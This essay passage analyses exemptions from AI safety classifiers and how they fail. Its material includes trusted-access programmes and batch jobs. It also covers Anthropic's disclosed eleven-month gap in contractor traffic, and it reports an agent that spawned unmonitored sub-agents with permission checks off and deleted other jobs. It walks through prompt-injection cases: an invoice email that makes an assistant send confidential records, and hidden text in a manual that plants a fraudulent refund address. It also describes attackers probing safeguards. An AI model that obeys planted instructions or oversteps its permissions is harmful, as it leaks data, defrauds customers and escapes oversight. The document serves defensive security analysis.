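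A provider that vets biologists therefore has to judge institutions and governments. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objects to leaving this to companies. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, he says they are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

In a clearer example of misused trusted access, members of a private Discord channel got into Claude Mythos in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it for selected partners only. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report, reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, along with information from a data leak at another company. A hardware passkey offers little protection when its owner is willing to log in for friends.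 The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites.

A good record can also mislead. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties (payments for reporting vulnerabilities) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. If so, they could have used those payments as evidence of responsible disclosure. Any scheme that gives independent researchers access to offensive tools based on their past reports would need other checks, because such a record is better evidence of skill than of honesty.

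Anthropic's rules for the Red Team tier include background checks, and organisations may add only people from the team named in the application. In-house teams need advance approval for each test, so a dishonest tester would have to deceive a colleague as well as the provider. Misuse is still possible despite these checks, and Anthropic may withdraw access from members who break its policies.

### Customers behind an exempt account

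OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* bars approved members from reselling their access, embedding it in a product or using it to serve customers. Without this rule, a security firm with 40 vetted employees could run a chatbot for 2,000 client organisations on its exempt account. Those clients could then send requests under looser safeguards without being vetted themselves, and the provider's logs might name only the firm.

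An unauthorised reseller can hide many people behind one account. Anthropic traced a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Another platform served dozens of life-science researchers and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Its operator returned within days after Anthropic banned the associated accounts. Anthropic doesn't describe either service as exempt from classifiers, but a reseller with an exempt account would have less need for a second model.

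Banning all customer work would hurt small companies that buy their security from specialists, so Anthropic allows some of it if the specialist gets separate approval for each service or product.

| Arrangement | What the customer can do | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, without prompting the model or reading its raw output | Accepts applications |
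| Constrained product | Use a tool built for defensive work, without directing the model or reading its raw output | Accepts applications for Defense Access and requires data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Anything else, including prompting the model directly | Not yet available |

The provider learns less from vetting the firm as the firm's customers gain more control over the model. In a managed service, an employee of the firm decides what to ask the model and reads the answer before the customer does. This is slow, and the employee may still not notice if a customer lies about owning the network they want tested.

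A constrained product, such as Anthropic's own code scanner, relies on its design instead. However, a scanner's customers still supply the code, which nobody has vetted and which may contain hidden instructions for the model.

Firms can also expose an exemption by accident, for example when a developer connects a customer application to the wrong account. In Anthropic's console, an exemption applies only to the workspaces an administrator selects, which can't include the default one, so customer traffic can run in a separate workspace with the ordinary safeguards. OpenAI likewise asks members to reserve an organisation or workspace for internal security work. On Anthropic's Team plan, firms can't separate traffic this way because approval covers every user, so they must not serve customers from the same organisation without approval for external use.

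### An honest employee and a poisoned email

Suppose a company gives each of its 500 employees an assistant that can read email, open shared files and send replies. The company's classifier for indirect prompt injection sometimes holds up harmless messages, so managers switch it off for staff, reasoning that employees won't attack their own employer.

An accounts clerk asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email and answer routine questions. One message looks like an invoice query, but its author has added text telling the assistant to find confidential supplier records and send them to an outside address. If the assistant treats that text as part of its task, it uses the clerk's permissions to open the records and then sends them. The clerk has done nothing wrong and may never notice. The logs record a trusted employee's assistant opening a file that the employee is allowed to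 open.

The managers meant to exempt 500 employees, but they also exempted the emails those employees receive from outside the company. If each employee receives 40 a day, that is 20,000 messages a day from people nobody had checked. The managers gained little in return, because a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless email in 1,000 would hold back 20 a day, or about one per employee every 25 working days.

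The email is an invented example, but criminals have used injection to steal from AI companies. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking attacker who injected instructions into an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests. This gave the attacker the credentials stored in the sandbox, including keys for several providers' models. The attacker used those keys to continue the attack on the vendor and other targets, then tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but never succeeded.

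Computer scientists call a program that misuses its authority in this way a confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to save output under that file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

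The clerk's assistant makes the same mistake when it uses the clerk's authority to carry out a stranger's instruction. Hardy's remedy was to have the user supply permission to write to a particular file along with the file's name, so that the compiler wouldn't use its own broader permission to write the user's output. A company can do something similar by giving the assistant only the permissions each task needs. For example, an assistant doesn't need permission to send files to new addresses when it is summarising email.

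The remedy works less well for language models. The compiler received the file name separately, so a programmer could tell where it came from. A model receives the clerk's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text, and labelling the parts doesn't guarantee that the model will distinguish them. An assistant with tight permissions can still do harm, since one that is allowed to reply to customers can send them something false.

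The company should have based its exemption on where text came from. It could skip the injection check on what the clerk types but still run it on emails, attachments, web pages and tool results, no matter who asked the assistant to read them. Text the clerk pastes in from elsewhere also needs the check.

Monitoring should also cover what the assistant does. Gary Barlet, an executive at Illumio, argues in FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* that a valid login doesn't show that what follows is safe. He cites a US defence agency's bulletin in which 44% of surveyed organisations had little or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing. Illumio sells security products, but the advice fits this case. An accounts assistant that suddenly sends supplier records to a new address deserves attention even if the clerk using it logged in correctly.

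### What an exemption remembers

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that a system should check that every access to every object is authorized, a principle they called complete mediation. They were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since. They also pointed out that the principle requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request.

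An exemption is based on a past check, so a provider may verify someone's identity and job in October and still rely on the result in March, after the person has moved to another company. The managers in the email example also failed to identify where each request came from, because they assumed the account owner had written everything the assistant read.

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about authority, so their principle implies that the provider should confirm, for each request, that the exemption still applies, not that a content classifier must block dangerous-looking requests from everyone. A few quick lookups can show whether the member is still approved, has logged in properly and is using the right workspace. Checking whether the request falls within the approved work is harder, because it requires reading the request.

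A classifier can still screen requests from trusted accounts if the provider changes what it blocks instead of switching it off, as Anthropic does with its tiers. A thief who took over a Defense Access account could use the exemption for malware analysis, but not for every kind of attack.

### Learning who gets waved through

When a system treats some people as safe in advance, attackers can try to find out who those people are. In *Carnival Booth* (2002), Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss analysed the US airline system that used passenger profiles to choose whom to search more closely. They argued that a terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights, note who was never singled out, and use one of those people for an attack. If searches were random, these flights would not help the group predict who would be searched.

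Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose random searches would stop 10% of attackers and a profile singles out 60% of them, so the profile looks six times as good. A group has five members, and the profile treats each of them independently and in the same way on every flight. The chance that it singles out all five is

0.6⁵ = 8%

In the other 92% of cases, the group can find at least one member whom the profile does not flag. The profile then stops only 8% of attacks, fewer than the random searches would.

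Attackers already probe AI safeguards by trial and error. Anthropic describes a campaign in which an AI lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Someone with a collection of stolen keys could similarly test them to learn which ones belonged to exempt customers.

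The comparison with airports is imperfect. An AI provider is easier to probe, because a practice flight requires a ticket and most of a day, while a test request takes seconds and costs very little. But a provider that keeps records can examine thousands of probes together, and a run of odd requests looks more suspicious than a passenger taking an ordinary flight.

Vetting also differs from a secret profile because Anthropic publishes what applicants need to show. An attacker has to forge or steal evidence rather than discover the criteria by trial and error, so Carnival Booth applies better to stolen accounts than to applications.

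Random selection is also harder to justify for AI requests than for airport passengers. Airports searched a minority of passengers because searches are slow, but a provider with efficient classifiers can check every request. Random selection is more useful for human review. If reviewers choose some of the exempt conversations at random, an attacker can't predict which ones they will read.

### Facebook's list of protected accounts

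Meta's cross-check programme on Facebook shows how an exemption meant to prevent mistakes can spread. The programme gave posts by selected accounts extra human review before enforcement. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) describes the aim as preventing over-enforcement, which includes removing posts that break no rules. Meta also told the Oversight Board, an independent body it funds to review its moderation, that cross-check helped manage relationships with business partners.

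The mistakes were a problem. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, according to a Board statement reproduced by TipRanks. Even 99% accuracy would mean a million errors daily.

R Street Institute's *Cross-Checking Cross Check* (2022) recounts how Facebook's cross-check list grew to include millions of people and often shielded abusive behaviour by prominent users. Harmful posts could stay up for days. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential 2019 review in which Meta staff wrote that listed people "can violate our standards without any consequences".

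The Oversight Board took up Meta's cross-check programme in October 2021, after the Wall Street Journal exposed it, and published its opinion in December 2022. Meta had defended the programme on human-rights grounds, but the Board found that its structure served business concerns more directly, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

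Meta's Oversight Board agreed that the company needed a way to correct moderation errors. It wanted Meta to correct them for all users, not only "a select few", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Meta Oversight Board calls for overhaul of controversial 'cross-check' system for VIPs*. The Board's 32 recommendations included more transparency, audits of the programme's effects and a more systematic approach to eligibility. Government figures could remain eligible, but only under published criteria.

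Cross-check protected people partly because they were famous or commercially valuable, whereas the cybersecurity programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI ask what work an applicant does. An AI provider still faces a similar temptation, because exempting a large customer that complains about wrongful blocks is quicker than improving the classifier. The provider then hears fewer complaints from the customers it listens to most, and the faulty checks stay in place for everyone else.

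Abuse of an AI exemption would also be harder for outsiders to notice. Facebook users could see the harmful posts that Meta left up, but a language model's answer normally goes only to the person who asked. Independent audits would therefore matter even more. An expiry date on each exemption would help limit the list's growth, because someone would regularly have to justify keeping each account on it.

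## Batch and offline jobs: why checks are dropped and what follows

Batch jobs are the usual candidates for an exemption besides vetted users. For example, a retailer might want summaries of a million product reviews by Monday. It doesn't need any of them sooner, so it uploads the requests in large files, with one request per line. The provider processes the files and returns the answers in separate files.

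Customers who accept delayed results pay half price. An OpenAI batch can hold 50,000 requests and has a completion window of 24 hours, according to the company's developer guide, *Batch API*. Claude batches can hold 100,000, and most finish within an hour, according to Anthropic's *Batch processing*. Microsoft's Azure also aims for 24 hours but lets late jobs keep running. Google was offering the same 50% discount by October 2024, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted.

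A company can also run an offline job on its own machines with an open-weight model. That traffic doesn't pass through any provider's classifier, so the only checks are the ones the company adds.

Most of the reasons for dropping safety checks on batch jobs are weaker than they seem. The reasons are that checks slow the job and add cost, no live user is present, the data is assumed to be internal, and one blocked item might break the whole job.

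### Is there time to check everything?

In the tests by Pal and colleagues, Uber's classifier handled 50 requests a second on a single accelerator. At that rate, a million input checks take

1,000,000 ÷ 50 = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

Checking the outputs too doubles this to about 11 hours, which is still less than half the completion window. The actual time could be shorter, because a batch job doesn't need the idle capacity that a live service keeps for its slowest requests.

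Long documents take longer to check. If each one fills five of the classifier's windows, a million documents need five million input checks, and the whole job takes about 33 hours on one accelerator or 17 on two. These estimates are optimistic because much of the classifier's speed came from reusing its work on instructions that never change, and the documents are all different. Renting a few more accelerators for a night would solve this. Pal and colleagues did not test indirect prompt injection, so their figures show how fast such a check can run but not whether theirs would catch a poisoned document.

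Since nobody is waiting for each response in a batch job, an operator can also use a slower and better check. GuardReasoner, the classifier that writes out its reasoning, took 792 ms per input, a delay that a chatbot user would notice. At that speed, a million inputs would take 220 hours on one machine. If a fast first stage escalated only 5.5% of them, GuardReasoner would need about 12 hours.

Delay can still matter if the operator runs the checks as batches too. OpenAI accepts batched requests to its moderation service, so an operator could check the inputs in one batch, run the model in a second and check the outputs in a third. Each batch may take 24 hours, so a one-day job could take three days. Running the checks live avoids the added delay.

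### Cost, internal data and the missing user

The batch discount makes a builder's own classifier look more expensive. If the classifier adds 10% to the price of a live call, it adds 20% to the price of a batched one. A batched call with the check still costs 60% as much as a live call without it, so the customer keeps most of the discount. For a provider whose checks need about 1% extra computing, skipping them saves even less.

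Companies usually call data "internal" because of where they keep it, even if outsiders wrote it. A support archive consists largely of messages from customers, and a recruitment database is full of CVs from strangers. An overnight job that processes this data may therefore include text from anyone who has written to the company.

Having no live user removes one danger. A chatbot user can try a jailbreak, read the answer and adjust the wording within seconds, whereas somebody who plants text in a document may never learn what the model did with it. But a live user is also the person most likely to notice a strange answer.

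### Where a blocked item goes

One blocked request shouldn't stop a batch. Anthropic processes each request independently, and OpenAI lists failed requests in a separate error file. In Amazon Bedrock, an error object replaces the output on the failed line, according to AWS's *View the results of a batch inference job*. If the whole job stops, the fault is probably in the customer's code.

Unnoticed refusals are a bigger problem. Because Anthropic lists refusals as successes, a program that checks only for errors may store a blank or incomplete summary. The program has to check the stop reason on every line.

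The operator then needs a quarantine queue, a separate store where flagged items wait for a decision while the rest of the job continues. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a job of a million items sends about 500 to the queue. No user is there to rephrase them, so the first step is usually to try another model. Anthropic can't reroute requests automatically inside a batch, and any item set to reroute comes back as an error. The operator has to collect the refused items and send them to the other model as a new batch or as live requests. The same model will usually refuse them again, and Anthropic charges for some refusals, including those on biology.

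A person can then review the remaining items. If all 500 needed two minutes each, the review would take about 17 hours. A 1% flag rate would produce 10,000 items and 333 hours of review, which would soon lead to calls to switch the classifier off. The flag rate therefore matters much more than the classifier's speed for batch work.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% on general traffic, so it may not apply to a particular dataset. An archive of malware reports, for example, could produce far more flags. A trial on a few thousand randomly chosen items would show whether it does before the full run.

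Discarding flagged items can leave a large gap in one topic even when few items are flagged overall. Suppose a hospital summarises a million incident reports, 2,000 of which concern poisonings, and the classifier flags 500 reports, all about poisonings. If those are discarded, the job is 99.95% complete, but a quarter of the poisonings are missing. Anyone who uses the results should know how many items are missing and what they were about.

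### What batches make worse

Scraped web pages and customers' uploads can contain hidden instructions, just as emails can. In a batch, the same hostile text may appear thousands of times. If a supplier hides an instruction in the footer of its product sheets and a retailer processes 3,000 of the sheets, a classifier that misses the footer once will probably miss it every time.

Repetition can also help the defender. The operator has the whole dataset before the run starts and can compare items with each other, which a live check can't do. It can then make one decision for a group of 3,000 identical footers, for example.

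Checking the uploaded files beforehand isn't enough if the model can use tools, because it may open web pages that were never in those files. Within a batch, Claude can search the web, open pages, run code and connect to outside services, and it can take more steps in one turn than in a live request. Bedrock's batches don't support tool calling, according to AWS's *Process multiple prompts with batch inference*, so they are safer in this respect. A poisoned document in a Bedrock batch can corrupt the text of an answer, but it can't make the model send data anywhere.

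Batches also let someone extract a large amount of output before anyone looks. OpenAI lets a customer create 2,000 batches an hour, which can hold up to 100 million requests in total, although a separate limit on queued tokens will normally stop the customer much sooner. At Claude Opus 5.5's batch price of $10 per million output tokens, 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $1,000, plus the charge for input. Someone with a stolen API key could submit all 100,000 requests as a single batch in the evening and have the results before the victim's staff arrive at work.

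Account-level penalties are too slow to prevent this theft. A batch finishes within a day, while OpenAI usually allows a week after a warning. A blocking classifier would act on each request in time, so dropping it removes the safeguard best suited to such fast theft.

Firms that process their customers' documents have another reason to record which customer supplied each one. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends attaching an end-user identifier to each request, so that OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole organisation. Batch requests accept the same parameters as live ones, so the firm can label each request in a batch with the customer it came from.

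### One poisoned document, from a night job to a live answer

Batch outputs often reach the public. Quora, a question-and-answer site, uses Claude batches to produce summaries and highlights for features its users see, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Message Batches API*. When a company stores such outputs, a mistake in one can cause harm weeks after the batch runs.

Every night, a hypothetical kitchen-appliance retailer summarises new product manuals, many of them uploaded by outside sellers, and adds the summaries to the search index behind its customer-service assistant. It runs no injection check on the manuals because it thinks of them as its own product data.

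One seller's blender manual contains an instruction in white text on a white background for any AI summarising the document to add that customers must confirm their card details at a certain web address to get a refund. The model follows the instruction. Its summary describes the blender accurately and ends with a sentence about refunds, in the same neutral style as the rest.

The retailer's software then stores the summary in the index, without the manual. The entry looks like the rest of the retailer's own help text, so a person or machine reading it can no longer tell that a stranger wrote the last sentence.

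A week later, a customer asks the live assistant how to return the blender. The assistant finds the summary and repeats the address. This time the retailer runs checks, but there is little for them to detect. The customer's question is harmless. An injection classifier checks the retrieved summary for instructions aimed at the model, but the summary now contains only a false statement about refunds. The answer looks like ordinary customer service.

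The retailer skipped the first check, which had the best chance of catching the attack because only the original manual contained text telling an AI what to do. The summarising job rewrote that instruction as a statement of fact, which is much harder to recognise as an attack.

If 200 customers a day receive the false address and the retailer finds out after ten days, 2,000 people have seen it. Deleting the manual doesn't remove the summary from the index or from any other systems that have copied it. To clean up quickly, the retailer needs a record linking each summary to its source document and to the job that produced it. Otherwise it may have to rebuild the entire index.

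The batch guides from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS don't describe any real incident of this kind. This is only weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because user guides seldom report failures and a company might never trace a false answer back to an overnight job. In the closest real case, an attacker injected instructions into an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox and stole its keys. Companies often run evaluations on batch services, although this sandbox may not have used one.

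### Do the providers filter batch jobs?

A company that skips its own checks may assume the provider's filters cover the batch. The table shows the situation as of early December 2026.

| Service | Do the live filters also cover batch jobs? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, classifiers can refuse individual batch items |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, for the content filters attached to the batch deployment |
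| OpenAI | Not stated in its batch or safety-check guides |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not stated in its batch guides |
| Google | Probably for the built-in protections, uncertain for the configurable filters |

Anthropic's guides explain how refusals appear in batch results, so its classifiers run on batch jobs. The guides don't specify whether the thresholds are the same as for live traffic.

On Azure, a batch job needs its own deployment, and according to Microsoft's *Getting started with Azure OpenAI batch deployments*, developers can attach content filters to it. A company that has tightened the filter on its live deployment should use the stricter filter on the batch deployment too. Azure's default policies are also meant to stop "user prompt injection attacks", according to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*. That phrase doesn't clearly cover instructions planted in a document, which are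 the main worry in a summarising job.

Azure's sample results for the older chat format include a verdict for each category of harm, so a developer can count the lines where one is missing. In the sample for the newer Responses format, the field for filter results is empty. It is unclear from the sample alone whether the filter didn't run or Azure doesn't report its verdict there.

OpenAI's batch requests go to the same endpoints as its live ones, so the same classifiers may well check them. But OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ* says batches don't support streaming, so its practice of holding back a suspected user's streamed answer can't apply to them. OpenAI could still check the finished answer before putting it in the results file.

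Bedrock is the most confusing case. Its configurable filters, called guardrails, are optional, and AWS's reference page for starting a batch, *CreateModelInvocationJob*, has no field for a guardrail. Since February 2026, customers have been able to write batch records in the Converse format, which they also use for live calls (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock batch inference now supports the Converse API format*, 2026). A live Converse call can name a guardrail, but AWS's *Format and upload your batch inference data* doesn't explain whether naming one in a batch record has any effect.

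In April 2026, AWS described guardrails that an administrator can enforce across a whole account for "all inference API calls", which may or may not include batch jobs. *Using responsible AI principles with Amazon Bedrock Batch Inference*, an AWS post from November 2024 republished by HKU SPACE, recommends running the guardrail over the outputs once the job has finished. This is a reasonable design on Bedrock, where the model can't use tools and so can't do anything irreversible before the check. It wouldn't have helped the appliance retailer much, because the false sentence about refunds looked harmless by then.

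No Google customer can switch off the company's built-in protections against severe harms, so these probably apply to batch jobs too. Developers have less reason to assume that the filters they configure themselves work the same way in batch jobs as in live requests.

A short test can settle most of these doubts. On Bedrock, for example, a developer could set a guardrail to block a made-up word, put the word in three records of a small batch, and check whether the guardrail blocks them. The test is worth repeating every few months because providers change these services often.

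### When lighter checks are reasonable

Some batch jobs process harmful content by design. Anthropic lists content moderation as a use for its batches, and a harassment filter would block the posts that a moderation job has to classify. If the model may answer only with one of five labels and the software rejects anything else, the worst a hostile post can cause is a wrong label for itself. Switching off the harassment filter for that job is therefore sensible.

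A museum that summarises 5,000 of its own catalogue entries also has a good case for skipping the checks. Its curators wrote every entry, the prompt never changes, the model has no tools, and an editor reads each summary before the museum publishes it. An injection check would have almost nothing to find, and the editor would probably notice a bad summary.

The museum's case depends on all of these conditions. The data must be closed, meaning that the museum knows who wrote it, which is a stricter requirement than keeping it on a private server. A fixed prompt prevents staff from using the job for something else, but it doesn't protect against hostile text in the documents, because the model reads the prompt and the documents together. If the model can open web pages, the data is no longer closed.

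Human review works only for small jobs. An editor who spends 30 seconds on each summary can read 5,000 in about 42 hours. A million would take more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work, so a company with that many summaries will read a sample at best. A sample gives a good estimate of how often the model makes ordinary mistakes, but it will probably miss a single poisoned document.

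Even the museum has little reason to ask its provider to switch off the classifiers for severe harms. They would rarely flag anything in a catalogue of paintings, and they cost almost nothing to run. The museum can skip the checks it would otherwise have to build itself, but that decision should apply only to this job. If a colleague later adds visitors' letters to the archive, or feeds the summaries to a chatbot before the editor has read them, the museum will need those checks.

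## Anthropic's eleven months of unchecked contractor traffic

In May 2025, Anthropic first released a model guarded by biological-weapons classifiers. From then until April 2026, apparently without Anthropic realising it, those classifiers blocked nothing on its human feedback platforms, where paid contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Companies use such ratings to train their models.

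Anthropic disclosed the unchecked traffic in its August *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the catastrophic risks its models pose. About 50,000 people with access to the platforms produced about 133 million exchanges. Three outside articles on the report give the same figures: The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

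### A setting meant for internal use

Traffic from the platforms carried a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The setting turned off the classifiers' blocking and logging, so reviewers could have found a suspicious conversation only by going back to the raw transcripts.

Somebody at Anthropic built the exemption on purpose, probably for good reasons, since staff who measure a model's dangerous knowledge need to see its answers. But nobody seems to have decided that 50,000 contractors should be exempt too. Some of them were red-teamers, who might have needed an exemption anyway. But the exemption covered a platform instead of named people, so anyone a vendor hired got it, whatever their job.

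The mistake was much worse because one setting controlled both blocking and flagging. If it had switched off only the blocking, the red-teamers could have worked as before and reviewers would still have received the flags.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection: control over who gets looser safeguards, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The plan remains on its page about the Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic intended careful vetting to compensate wherever it loosened the classifiers for a partner. On the feedback platforms, outside vendors did the vetting, and one setting both removed the blocking and left reviewers without flagged conversations. Several layers are much safer than one only if a single mistake can't disable most of them.

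Anthropic has other monitors for its internal traffic, but they were a poor substitute. According to ai.rud.is, they cover much of the traffic from common coding agents but only about 0.02% of ordinary conversations, and those inconsistently. They also check for models deceiving users or sabotaging their own work, not for people asking about pathogens. None of the three accounts mentions whether contractor traffic reached these monitors.

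They also don't name the models that the contractors used during the gap. Anthropic puts its biological classifiers only on its stronger models, so the gap mattered only for those models. In February 2026, the most capable model with these protections was Claude Opus 4.6 and the most capable without them was Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month. Some of the 133 million exchanges may have involved models like Sonnet 4, which had no such classifier for ordinary customers either.

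### Who could get in

Outside vendors hired and vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 threat actors are individuals or small groups with limited resources who try to make known chemical or biological weapons, the less sophisticated of the two such threats Anthropic defines. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, which is far more useful to an attacker than rating a fixed set of answers.

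In a footnote, Anthropic accepts that a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, for instance as a red-teamer. By comparison, Anthropic requires background checks for the security testers in its Red Team tier.

Some contractors did abuse their access in a separate incident on the same platforms. In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip and confirmed that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

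The three accounts don't explain how Anthropic discovered the larger gap or what it changed to close it. The tip arrived in the month the gap ended, so the investigation into the stolen key may have exposed the missing classifiers, but this is a guess.

A later Anthropic post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, reports that offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of the company's frontier agents. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These measures address the same kind of mistake, but they apply to Anthropic's own agents, not its contractors.

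### The missing flags

A rough calculation, which is not Anthropic's own, suggests that the gap was detectable almost immediately. At the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic measured for its probe-based classifiers, the contractors' traffic would have produced

133,000,000 × 0.0005 = 66,500 flags

That is about 200 a day for eleven months. The logs for this traffic contained none.

The true number could have been quite different. Older classifiers would have checked most of this traffic, and the previous generation's rate of 0.073% would give about 97,000 flags. Contractors also use the models differently from customers. A contractor comparing two versions of a Python function will almost never trigger a biology classifier, but a red-teamer looking for dangerous answers may trigger it repeatedly. Exchanges with the weaker models would have added no flags.

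None of these differences could plausibly reduce the number of flags to zero. If the real flag rate were a hundred times lower, the classifiers would still have produced about two flags a day. Eleven months without a flag would be unsurprising only if the rate were below roughly one in 44 million.

However, an engineer who saw zero flags might not have worried. Traffic with the internal-use setting was supposed to produce none, because the setting turned off the logging. The volume was a better clue, since the platforms carried about 400,000 exchanges a day from 50,000 people, far more than Anthropic employs. Someone had to notice both that the traffic produced no flags and that there was far too much of it to be internal.

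### The search for misuse

Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the affected period, prompting it to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The table uses figures from The Next Web, with the red-teaming total calculated by subtraction.

| Source of the transcripts | Flagged as high risk | Read by staff |
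|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

The 1,197 flags are consistent with the estimate of 66,500 because most ordinary classifier flags are false alarms, one long transcript can produce many flags, and Sonnet 5 searched for high-risk conversations.

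The search is fairly good evidence that contractors weren't openly asking for help with weapons, but weaker evidence about anyone trying to hide it. A malicious person would be hardest to spot among the red-teamers, because their job is to ask dangerous questions, and staff read only 30 of their 378 transcripts. Even if all 30 were harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been concerning, at 95% confidence. Anthropic should have read all of them. At 20 minutes each, the remaining 348 would have taken one person about three weeks.

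Sonnet 5 may also have missed carefully worded requests, as the open classifiers in Karne's tests often did. The search covered the human side of each conversation, so it may have missed innocent-looking questions that drew dangerous answers. The result would be much easier to interpret with an estimate of how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 misses, but none of the three accounts gives one.

Anthropic reached its conclusion partly because most of the conversations were short, and it thinks a weapon maker would need weeks of help. But the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each. A contractor with months of access could have spread a project over dozens of short conversations. To rule this out, reviewers would have to group the transcripts by worker, and none of the accounts reports that they did.

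thezvi also doubts that an attacker needs prolonged help. Someone who already has most of the skills may be stuck on one or two steps, and a single good answer could then matter a great deal. This is a reasonable objection, although Anthropic is probably right that most attackers would need help with more than one step.

The strongest reason to expect that no harm occurred is that very few people want to build a biological weapon. If, for illustration, one person in a million would try to use such access for that purpose, the chance of finding at least one among 50,000 randomly chosen people would be about 5%. The contractors aren't a random sample, though, because a determined attacker could apply for the job to get this access. But few attackers would have applied without knowing that the classifiers were off, and no account suggests that anyone outside Anthropic knew.

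Anthropic also relies on an absence of evidence when it assesses the risk from its exempt agents. An attacker could use indirect prompt injection to make an agent that runs without biological classifiers work on a weapon. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that an attacker would get serious help this way. It reasons that if hijacking such agents were easy, criminals would already be doing it to get free computing for ordinary work, and no large operation of that kind is known. The argument is sensible, but it depends on victims noticing the hijacking, and the contractor case shows that exempt traffic can go unexamined for a long time.

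### The corrected risk rating

Anthropic published its February report while the gap was still open. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and its list of protections included manual vetting of users with classifier exemptions. At the time, about 50,000 people effectively had an exemption without being vetted.

The August report revised the February rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic explained that the earlier assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company was right to change the rating even though its search found no misuse, because the rating concerns how likely harm was at the time, not whether it happened. It is unclear how much the estimate changed, since thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates the two ratings.

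Anthropic also wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right worry. If he heard that someone had got past Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found traffic the classifiers didn't cover, rather than a jailbreak.

Other incidents in the August report support that suspicion. In one, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents, also unmonitored, with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

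In another case, Anthropic misconfigured the filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. A broken classifier that blocks nothing can go unnoticed for months because users have no reason to complain, whereas they would complain within minutes if it blocked everything.

### What outsiders made of it

The Next Web called the contractor gap the most serious thing in the document, although most coverage led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models. ai.rud.is argued that a failure that lasted eleven months and also stopped the logging that would have recorded it was not minor, whatever the outcome.

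thezvi was more favourable to the company. He criticised how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect, but he had expected errors at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. Assuming that it wasn't leaving out the worst ones, he found the report as a whole moderately reassuring. He also thought that "low, but not negligible" was a reasonable rating of the biological risk for now.

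Anthropic deserves credit for searching its old traffic, publishing the numbers and correcting its own rating. But it also chose the model for the search, read the transcripts and decided what they meant, so outsiders can't check whether it missed something or judged a conversation too leniently.

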